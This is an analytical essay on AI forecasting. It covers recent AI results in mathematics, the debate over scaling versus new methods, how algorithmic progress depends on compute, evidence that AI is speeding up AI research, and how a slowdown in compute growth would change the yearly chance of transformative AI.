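Mathematics seemed a good place to look for a missing ability, because solving an open problem takes more than recall. In February 2026, AI systems had a week to solve ten research problems, and the results were mixed. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" but advised reading the fine print.

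The autumn results were much bigger. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves whose proof implies several other famous conjectures. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In early December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 were counterexamples, so the models were doing more than searching for exceptions.

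These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only recombine what they have read. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, compared the models in *Transformer* to a net that always has some holes, however densely it is woven. He might say that the proofs recombine existing ideas in very long and clever ways. But if recombination can settle problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades, it may be enough to transform much of science.

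The proofs are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check. A computer can verify every line of a proof, and the local smoothing proof was in the proof-checking language Lean a day after the models found it. Marcus objected in a post on X that nobody has shown that success on checkable problems carries over to other work, and that outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. Failed attempts add to the cost but don't affect whether a proof is right. His first objection is stronger. An older essay, *So far, bigger and bigger language models have proven more and more capable*, predicted that models would teach themselves only in exceptional fields, and suggested programming as one. Mathematics and programming have so far been the great successes of reinforcement learning.

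However, checkable and uncheckable work overlap. A finished proof is easy to check, but nobody grades the choice of which intermediate result to aim for, and a bad choice may waste weeks. Models that find long proofs must have become fairly good at such choices. This is some evidence that judgement can develop from training on final answers alone, at least when the final answer is clear.

### Are reasoning models scale or insight?

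Both sides cite reasoning models as evidence. Believers in scaling point out that developers increased the compute for reinforcement learning about a millionfold, by Ord's estimate, and that scores rose steadily with it. Sceptics point out that the results of pretraining were disappointing until somebody found a new method that worked. Beren Millidge (2026) warns in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that scaling is less simple than people now assume, and developers have moved from scaling parameters to scaling data, then reinforcement learning and thinking time. Sutskever asked whether a new training method is scaling or "just using your resources".

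Reasoning models needed both the new method and large-scale compute. More pretraining without the method would probably have left ARC scores very low for years. But the method needed compute to provide a capable base model and to get from o1 to the models of 2026. This refutes both the view that compute alone is enough and the view that large-scale compute has stopped mattering.

Forecasting from the returns to one method is risky. Someone who extrapolated from pretraining in mid-2024 would have expected slow progress, and would have been wrong within months. But nobody can count on another new method arriving on schedule. If new methods arrive at a steady rate regardless of compute, the yearly chance of transformative AI would barely fall when compute growth slows. It would fall further if researchers need large experiments to find those methods.

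A forecaster could reasonably count reasoning models as half insight and half scale, but should then count future advances the same way. It would be inconsistent to credit past gains to "scaling" in this broad sense and then assume that future gains will come only from more chips. So would treating every new method as proof that scaling had failed, since companies that scale also look for new methods.

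### What the sceptics still have

The sceptics' best remaining evidence is about reliability. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models' time horizon falls from over 16 hours at a 50% success rate to about three hours at 80%. If models made random mistakes at a constant rate, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would imply a horizon of about five hours at 80%. The lower actual figure suggests that models can't do some tasks at all, even fairly short ones. With a constant rate of mistakes, models would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of under 15 minutes, and many employers need at least that much reliability.

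Work that requires a lot of context also remains difficult for AI. In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described spending over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his own production work. He concluded that large companies had failed to reorganise around AI because it is hard to get normal human labour out of these models, not because the companies were stuffy. AI has improved a lot since then, but it has solved famous problems in mathematics while still being unable to do most office jobs, which is roughly the pattern he would predict.

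Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that Stanford's long-running study of AI found in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits and that AI was not yet covering its costs. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, accepts that things are arguably improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That is narrower than his 2022 claim. AI could still transform the economy even if it is a bad investment, as railways did despite being a bad investment for many of the people who paid for them.

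Both sides need to say in advance what would change their minds. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims about scaling. The first is that error falls as a power of compute, which an experiment can refute. The second is that new abilities will emerge as error falls, which they consider unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. The sceptics' claim that something is missing is also unfalsifiable unless they say what it is.

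The clearest test of whether scaling brings weak returns would compare two models that differ only in training compute. If several companies found that a tenfold increase in compute hardly lengthened the tasks a model could do, that would seriously weaken the case for further scaling. A nearly threefold gain in task length, like the past one, would count against the sceptics. Scores on saturated benchmarks can't settle this, because a model that already gets 97.6% has almost no room to improve.

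Patel's example of the biologist suggests a better test for missing abilities than any mathematics problem. A model would spend a few weeks in an unfamiliar laboratory or office, with the ordinary corrections a new employee gets and no special training. If larger versions of today's models learned the job about as fast as a person, Patel and Sutskever would be wrong about what scale can do. If models kept succeeding at checkable tasks as compute grew by several more orders of magnitude but still couldn't learn such a job, forecasters should put much more weight on "no amount suffices". If a new training method let models learn the job, it would be another case like reasoning models, and forecasters would have to ask how much compute it took to find the method.

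## How much better algorithms depend on more compute

Algorithmic progress will slow along with compute growth if researchers need ever bigger experiments to find better methods, or if those methods help only in bigger training runs. Sceptics who expect later gains to come from insight tend to assume that insight can make up for slower compute growth, which requires that neither condition holds.

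### What the efficiency figures measure

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs 10<sup>21</sup>, the gain is threefold. Researchers can measure the gain by training models with both methods and comparing the results. More often they fit a curve to published results from many developers, which takes much less compute but relies on more assumptions.

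Most estimates are close to threefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) gives a much higher figure, 13-fold a year, but for something different:

| Estimate | Improvement per year | What has become cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× | Training a model to predict text equally well |
| 80,000 Hours | about 3× | Training a model to the same performance, across many kinds of model |
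| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | Training a model to the same time horizon |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13× | Getting the same benchmark score, in money |

In Epoch AI's example, using a finished model to score 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Chips do about 1.49 times as much per dollar each year, so without cheaper chips the 13-fold yearly fall in cost would be about ninefold. Some of the rest probably comes from distillation, which still depends on large training runs. A ninefold fall in the cost of using AI is therefore compatible with a threefold fall in the compute needed to train it.

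Whitfill and colleagues inferred their figure from the growth in time horizons, which is 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months. Based on the Llama and Qwen models they studied, that growth takes nearly 14 times as much effective compute each year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so the remaining factor of about 3.5 is attributed to better algorithms. Unlike the text-prediction estimate, this one includes gains from the later stages of training, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

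Epoch AI warns that some estimates would change by almost a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions. It also suspects that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. The threefold figure is a reasonable summary of past studies, but it's much less certain than the growth of compute.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Many of the most important new methods save a different fraction of compute in a large training run than in a small one. Compute and algorithmic efficiency are therefore not separate, although the definition of effective compute suggests they are by multiplying them together. If they were separate, a method that saves two-thirds of the compute in a small run would also save two-thirds in a large one.

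*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper discussed in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, tested experimentally how much the gains from better algorithms depend on compute. The largest effect came from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. At about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, a Transformer needed a sixth of the compute that an LSTM needed for the same result, and at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP it needed one twenty-eighth. The extrapolated gain at the amount of compute used for the first Transformers in 2017 was about 91-fold.

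The next most important change was a new rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. OpenAI researchers published one rule in 2020, and the Chinchilla study replaced it in 2022. At 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP the two rules work about equally well, but in the largest training runs the newer one cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten or more.

Smaller refinements added surprisingly little. A set of changes to the original Transformer produced a 1.3-fold gain when combined, although multiplying their separately measured gains would give 3.5-fold.

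The paper estimates that the total gain from better algorithms between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold, or 3.5-fold a year, which fits the usual estimates. If compute had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the same inventions would have produced only a 155-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, about half of the progress therefore depended on growing compute. The Transformer alone accounts for most of the remaining gain. Part of the apparently steady progress comes from one invention becoming more valuable as people train larger models, rather than from new inventions.

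The 155-fold figure describes a world stuck at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, hundreds of millions of times less than Grok 4's training run, so it doesn't forecast what would happen if compute stopped growing now. The figure would be different at another level of compute. It may also assume too large a gain at small scale. The paper counts mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each word, as a twofold gain at any size. Two other studies found gains of sevenfold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>, and in both the gain grew with compute.

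Nobody has measured reinforcement learning in this way. It can only reinforce successes, so a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing, and small models level off well below large ones. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but doesn't consider the evidence conclusive.

Scale also makes good methods easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss an advantage that large. A researcher limited to experiments below 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would have had little reason to prefer the Chinchilla rule, because its advantage appears only above that level.

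Methods that work best at large scale give more help to laboratories with more compute, so a laboratory with few chips is less likely to overtake the leaders through good ideas alone. Epoch AI points out that new methods narrow the gap only if they help the laboratory with less compute more. A method that helps both equally leaves a tenfold difference in compute as important as before.

### A model in which compute drives both

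Whitfill and colleagues' model makes the dependence explicit. It has two equations:

> time horizon = F(A × C)
>
> dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. In it, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

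Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>. More experiments push it up, and past progress pulls it down. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the two forces eventually balance, and then:

> growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are in orders of magnitude per year. If experimental compute stopped growing, each new idea would take longer than the last, and algorithmic progress would fade out. When compute is growing as fast as it is now, a change in its growth rate moves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halfway to its new level within months.

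Putting the two equations together gives the growth of the time horizon:

> growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. Based on the Llama and Qwen models, its value appears to be about 0.45. If training and experiments each keep the same share of a company's research compute, everything in the brackets rises and falls with the total, so halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

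An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. With these numbers, ten times more training compute lengthens the time horizon 2.8-fold if algorithms stay the same. Ten times more compute for both training and experiments lengthens it 7.7-fold once algorithms have improved in response. In orders of magnitude, almost half of the benefit of compute comes from the better algorithms it makes possible.

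The result requires γ to stay constant. The model implies that it did until 2025, because OpenAI's time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates until then. The comparison of models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families was a separate check. One shared slope fitted all 30 data points with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit), or 0.949 after correcting for some models' inefficient balance of size and data.

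The fit is good, but the check covers only two families, a small sample, and only the first equation. Algorithms barely differ within a family, so the comparison can't test whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. About half of the result depends on assuming that it does.

### What the model predicts

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that, under OpenAI's spending plans, AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks four years later, in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, they forecast a seven-year delay.

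The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away. If the rate of progress halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 happens a year late, because one year's progress now takes two. A milestone due at the start of 2035 happens seven years late. Milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown aren't delayed.

They also tried a version in which returns to compute gradually shrink, since the line for Llama and Qwen flattened slightly at the top. It fitted a little better, with an R² of 0.972, and predicted that a slowdown would delay week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. If returns do shrink, the main forecast underestimates the delay.

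Leaving out researchers makes little difference, as long as the researchers are human. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let labour and compute both contribute to new ideas, with labour counting for two-thirds. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows growth in the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% when labour is left out. Staff numbers grow too slowly to make up for much of the lost compute, and a company that can't afford more chips may also hire fewer people.

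Research labour would have to grow far faster to make up completely for the lost compute. On the appendix's figures, if compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, labour would have to grow about 7.6-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, labour would have to grow about 15-fold a year. No company can hire that quickly, but AI might supply the labour.

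### The trend has sped up since

The model describes a time horizon that doubled every seven months. 80,000 Hours reports that it has doubled every four months since 2024, growing eightfold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

Growth in compute can't explain in any simple way why the time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four. If the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, that change would take compute growth of about 14-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. The compute available to OpenAI grew only about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. Doubling every four months makes the time horizon eight times longer in a year, which takes about 100 times more effective compute in the model with γ at 0.45. If training compute supplied four- or fivefold, algorithms must have supplied a strangely large 20- to 25-fold in a single year.

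Algorithms may really have improved that much, since reasoning models were invented during this period. The slope measured on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which came out before most developers had adopted reasoning training, may also be too low for newer models. In the same period, developers made early gains by scaling up reinforcement learning while it still used little compute. They can't repeat those gains now that reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute.

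The newest measurements are also very uncertain. In January, Cotra expected the best model to reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The record was then about five hours. Within weeks, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and for many of them it has only guessed how much time a person would need.

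Still, the faster trend makes the 2033 forecast look late. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours that the best models had reached by October 2026. At four months per doubling, AI gets there around the end of 2027, and even at seven months, in late 2028. Compute growth will probably not have slowed much by then. A slowdown is more likely to delay the 80% milestone, which is 5.8 doublings from the present three hours. Reaching it takes until September 2028 at the faster pace and early 2030 at the slower one.

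### AI as a researcher

AI now does some of the research work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, though, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR takes no payment for its assessments (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though AI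 companies give it free use of their models.

The central estimate has a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's unreleased models make it difficult to read the results as one big jump, at the model Mythos, with otherwise no change in pace, although the public models alone allow that reading.

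METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

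Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing research rather than more compute. In a securities filing at the start of November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought the company had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

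On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. So Anthropic and METR agree that a doubling is close or has already happened, but Anthropic has not confirmed that its current models caused one.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

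If AI has doubled the pace of progress without extra compute, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both training compute and better methods, so if training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

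Better methods need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discovery two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, because several months of fast progress use up more of the easy ones. Allowing for this, she estimates that labour must increase roughly tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff report an increase of about twelvefold.

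A tenfold speed-up in this sense is more than a tenfold larger team, because it is as if each researcher had ten working days in every calendar day. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up in the same way: Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff could each do four hours' work in an hour. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that the company had reached that point. He had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, so METR's estimate surprised him too.

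*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the step that holds experiments constant. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to give them more compute. METR excluded faster growth in *training* compute, but a lot of research compute is used for other work. Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step after experiments at many sizes, synthetic data and models that the company never releases.

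Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to:

> labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If methods are improving three times as fast as before and research compute has followed its old path, labour must have risen 7.4-fold. If research compute has also risen to three times its old path, labour need only have tripled. He calculates that allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

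This is an inference from incentives, since Anthropic hasn't published how much its experimental compute grew. If the company bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, AI arguably caused the acceleration from that compute too. But the distinction between the effects of AI and compute matters if compute growth slows, because then the company can't respond to better AI researchers by giving them more chips.

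### Could AI speed up research without more compute?

Tadepalli thinks that labour and compute are each only as useful as the other allows, since researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. People who expect a rapid feedback loop think that enough labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. The formulas already mentioned give very different answers when AI multiplies research labour by ten and experimental compute stays the same:

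| What produces better algorithms | Speed of algorithmic progress, at first |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute only (Whitfill and colleagues' main model) | unchanged |
| Labour and compute equally (Cotra) | 3.2 times as fast |
| Labour slightly more than compute (Tadepalli) | 3.5 times as fast |
| Labour only | 10 times as fast |

Whitfill and colleagues assume the first row partly for simplicity, and acknowledge that it rules out a feedback loop driven by software alone. METR's finding counts against that assumption, unless Anthropic's experimental compute grew much faster than before. The last row isn't believable either, since AI companies wouldn't spend so much on experiments if they could do without them.

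The middle rows also have a weakness, because they imply that enough labour could get any amount of progress from the same chips, and in practice there is probably a ceiling. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones early and catch bugs before they waste a run. If all of this got three times as much out of each chip, progress could be at most three times as fast, however many AI researchers the company ran. Small experiments help only when their results carry over to large models, and in the case of the Chinchilla rule they wouldn't have.

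Even if labour can replace some compute, a feedback loop keeps accelerating progress only if it more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour gives a rough condition for this, assuming that experimental compute is fixed and that each improvement in algorithms increases the amount of research AI can do. On their figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must roughly triple useful research labour for progress to keep accelerating. If research labour only doubles, the loop still helps, but each round is slower than the one before.

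It isn't clear which is true. The cost of using AI falls about ninefold a year after adjusting for better chips, while training efficiency improves threefold. If research labour grew ninefold each time efficiency tripled, it would be well above the threshold. But ten copies of an AI don't do ten times as much useful research as one, for the same reasons that ten people don't. Part of the fall in cost also comes from small models that learn from larger ones, and fixed compute would limit the supply of larger ones. However, newer AI researchers may be better as well as cheaper, and the cost figures don't include that improvement in quality.

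Scale-dependent methods make the prospect even harder to judge. Forethought argues that they could support either side. Past progress at a fixed level of compute was slower than the usual figures suggest, so future progress without compute growth might be slow too. But each new level of compute may allow methods that didn't work before. AI researchers with access to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP might then find many methods that nobody could have found at 10<sup>27</sup>. Fast compute growth would then still matter for a feedback loop that later ran on software alone, because it would determine how many methods there were to find.

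Forecasters still disagree, though less than they used to. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

The most useful missing number is how much of the recent acceleration would have happened if experimental compute had kept growing at its earlier rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI does and how they divide up their compute. If AI's share of the work kept rising and progress kept accelerating while experimental compute grew no faster than before, Whitfill and colleagues'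 proportional rule would be wrong for the years that matter most. If progress sped up only at companies that also gave their researchers much more compute, the sceptics would have to explain how insight could drive progress once compute runs short.

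## What happens to the yearly chance if compute growth slows

Growth in AI compute will probably slow sharply around 2029. If the threshold argument is right, the yearly chance of transformative AI should then fall. How far it falls depends mostly on whether researchers keep finding new methods as quickly as before.

### "This decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner made the case in an addendum to the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, headed "It's this decade or bust". He thought effective compute was growing unusually fast because of three one-time gains. The first is spending. Once a single training run costs about a trillion dollars, which he thought possible by the end of the decade, budgets can't grow much faster than the economy, which grows about 2% a year. The second is adapting chips to AI, by moving from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and from high-precision numbers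 to less precise ones that chips can process faster. The third is talent. By 2030 a large share of the world's best technical people may already be working on AI, and they will have found the easier improvements.

If spending grows by 2% a year and chips double in power every two years, compute grows about 1.4-fold a year, compared with about fivefold recently. *Slowdown After 2028* arrives at the same slow rate. It projects that the largest training systems will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take another 22 years to grow 2,000-fold again. If a forecaster gives each period a 30% chance of producing transformative AI, assuming it hasn't arrived before, the yearly chance is 5.8% in the first period and 1.6% in the second. A commenter thought 1.4-fold was too low and suggested 1.56-fold, which shortens the second period to 17 years and raises its yearly chance to 2.1%.

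An article in Lawfare objected that Aschenbrenner's dates depend on several leaps of faith, and that the remaining problems will take new tools and more time to solve. If time matters more than compute, AGI would come later than he expected, but there would be no particular reason to expect the yearly chance to fall in 2030.

Aschenbrenner also argued that the most likely single year for AGI is in the late 2020s, even for people whose median is later. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues likewise chose 2027 as the most likely year in *AI 2027* (2025), although their medians were somewhat later. Naming an early most likely year is a weaker claim than "this decade or bust". Even if the yearly chance is steady, the most likely single year is the next one, so an early most likely year is not evidence that the forecaster expects the yearly chance to fall.

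In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that after 2030 "the yearly probability of AGI craters", because compute can't keep growing at this rate and researchers will also have used up the easy algorithmic gains. He also described AGI forecasts as lognormal, which means that they form a bell curve when time is on a logarithmic scale. That shape alone produces a much gentler fall. For example, if the median is seven years away and there is about a two-thirds chance that AGI takes between 2.6 and 19 years, the yearly chance peaks at 12% after four or five years. It is still 9% after fifteen, so a fall as steep as the one Patel predicts would have to come from the slowdown in compute and research.

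### The window from 2028 to 2032

In his 80,000 Hours article, Benjamin Todd expects that by around 2028–2032, either AI will earn enough to pay for its own growth and do a good part of its own research, or progress will slow. He thinks that if only compute growth slowed, progress that would otherwise take two years would take three to five. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, it could take five to seven. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, a rate no company can sustain for long. Todd expects the supply of researchers to start running short in the early 2030s.

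He describes three scenarios, which assume no major pause in AI development:

- In the fast scenario (40%), transformative AI arrives in the next few years.
- In the medium scenario (30%), it hasn't arrived by 2029 and progress slows, but AI is already close enough to get there before 2036.
- The remaining 30% is mostly a long scenario, in which AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but can't do long, loosely defined work.

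Todd adds that these weights can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

The weights imply rough yearly chances if the fast scenario covers everything up to the end of 2029. A 40% chance of arrival between October 2026 and then is about 15% a year. The medium scenario's 30% is half of the remaining 60%, which over six years is about 11% a year. The yearly chance therefore falls by only about a quarter. The probability of arrival in any particular calendar year falls further, from about 12% to 5%, mostly because transformative AI may already have arrived.

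On these numbers, the large fall in the yearly chance comes after 2035. If transformative AI then arrived within thirty years in half of the remaining cases, the yearly chance over that period would be 2.3%. "This decade or bust" overstates Todd's view, because he gives so much weight to the possibility that AI will be nearly good enough when the slowdown begins.

### Two routes to transformative AI

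Transformative AI could arrive by a scale route, in which developers keep adding compute to known methods until it is enough, or by an insight route, in which somebody finds a new method that works with the compute already available.

In the earlier example, where half of the initial probability was on "no amount suffices" and five years of fast growth have passed, the yearly chance from the scale route is 3.9% if compute grows 4.5-fold a year and 1.1% if it grows 1.5-fold. For the insight route, we assume a yearly chance of 2% while compute is growing fast. Todd thinks fundamental advances like deep learning or the transformer come about every ten years, so 2% would be about right if one in five of them were enough for transformative AI.

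Together the two routes have a yearly chance of 5.9%, slightly less than the sum of their separate chances, because adding them would count twice the small chance that both succeed in the same year. If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold and insight doesn't depend on it, the total falls to 3.1%. If insight instead slows in proportion to compute growth, measured in orders of magnitude, the insight route drops to 0.5% and the total to 1.6%. Over ten years at those rates, the chance of transformative AI is 27% in the first case and 15% in the second.

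The assumption matters more to people who expect more from insight:

| Insight route while growth is fast | Total, fast growth | Total, slow growth, insight unaffected | Total, slow growth, insight slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 2.4% |

Someone who gives the insight route a 5% chance each year could expect the slowdown to cut the total yearly chance by less than a third or by almost three-quarters, without changing any other assumption.

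Todd's estimates of how much progress would slow can be applied to the same 5.9%. If two years of progress take three to five years, the yearly chance falls to between 2.4% and 3.9%. If they take five to seven years, it falls to between 1.7% and 2.4%.

Sceptics of scaling can object that a new method might arrive at any time. Todd partly agrees. He says new drivers of progress have appeared every year or two, because researchers notice when an old one is weakening and look for another. But he expects this to continue only while compute and talent keep growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving compute growth also halves the growth of time horizons, which supports the proportional assumption.

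Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, gave a reason to think a more efficient learning method could arrive without much more compute. He estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and expected training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. If AI could learn as much from the same compute as the best human learners, developers would already have enough compute for vastly superhuman AI, and would still have enough after growth slowed. But researchers might need large experiments to find such a method, even if using it took little compute.

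The yearly chance probably wouldn't fall all at once. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thinks that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use their newest systems well, and they can keep finding improvements with the chips they have. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that even a complete freeze on compute and hiring would take two or three years to halve algorithmic progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress slows within months. With the longer delay, the total in the example would first drop to around 3.1% and then fall gradually towards 1.6%.

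### What published forecasts imply

Few forecasters publish yearly chances, but rough ones can be worked out from a median date or the chance of arrival by some year.

Of recent forecasts, the AI Futures Project's puts the most probability on the near term. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a yearly chance of roughly 31–60%, counting from 10 November 2026.

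They reached this mainly by extrapolating trends inside AI companies. Recent gains in AI's research taste, its judgement about which research to pursue, point to AI better than human researchers by July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The group also ran its larger model, and among the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, the median date was February 2027. That date moved later when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May 2026. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the same model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. After a miss this large, the model may need more than new inputs, and the group hasn't settled what went wrong.

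The AI Futures Project's model sets an amount of effective compute that AI needs to take over coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways to estimate that amount, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and one from revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, the group expects compute growth to slow gradually. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which follows the group's forthcoming work, puts growth in the world's AI compute at 3.4-fold a year historically, about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031.

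That slowdown comes too late to change a forecast for 2027 much, but it matters if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028. In the two-route example, if compute grew 1.25-fold instead of 1.5-fold and insight slowed in proportion, the total yearly chance would fall from 1.6% to 0.9%.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years, with a median of about 20 years. These estimates imply a nearly constant yearly chance of 3.5% in the first decade and 3.3% in the second.

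Erdil gets a flat yearly chance without assuming that compute keeps growing fast. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could pay for data centres that do 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second, about ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> at the end of 2024, so reaching 10<sup>26</sup> would take growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. The yearly chance stays level because he thinks most of the likely thresholds for transformative AI are still far above today's compute, so even slow growth would keep reaching new ones.

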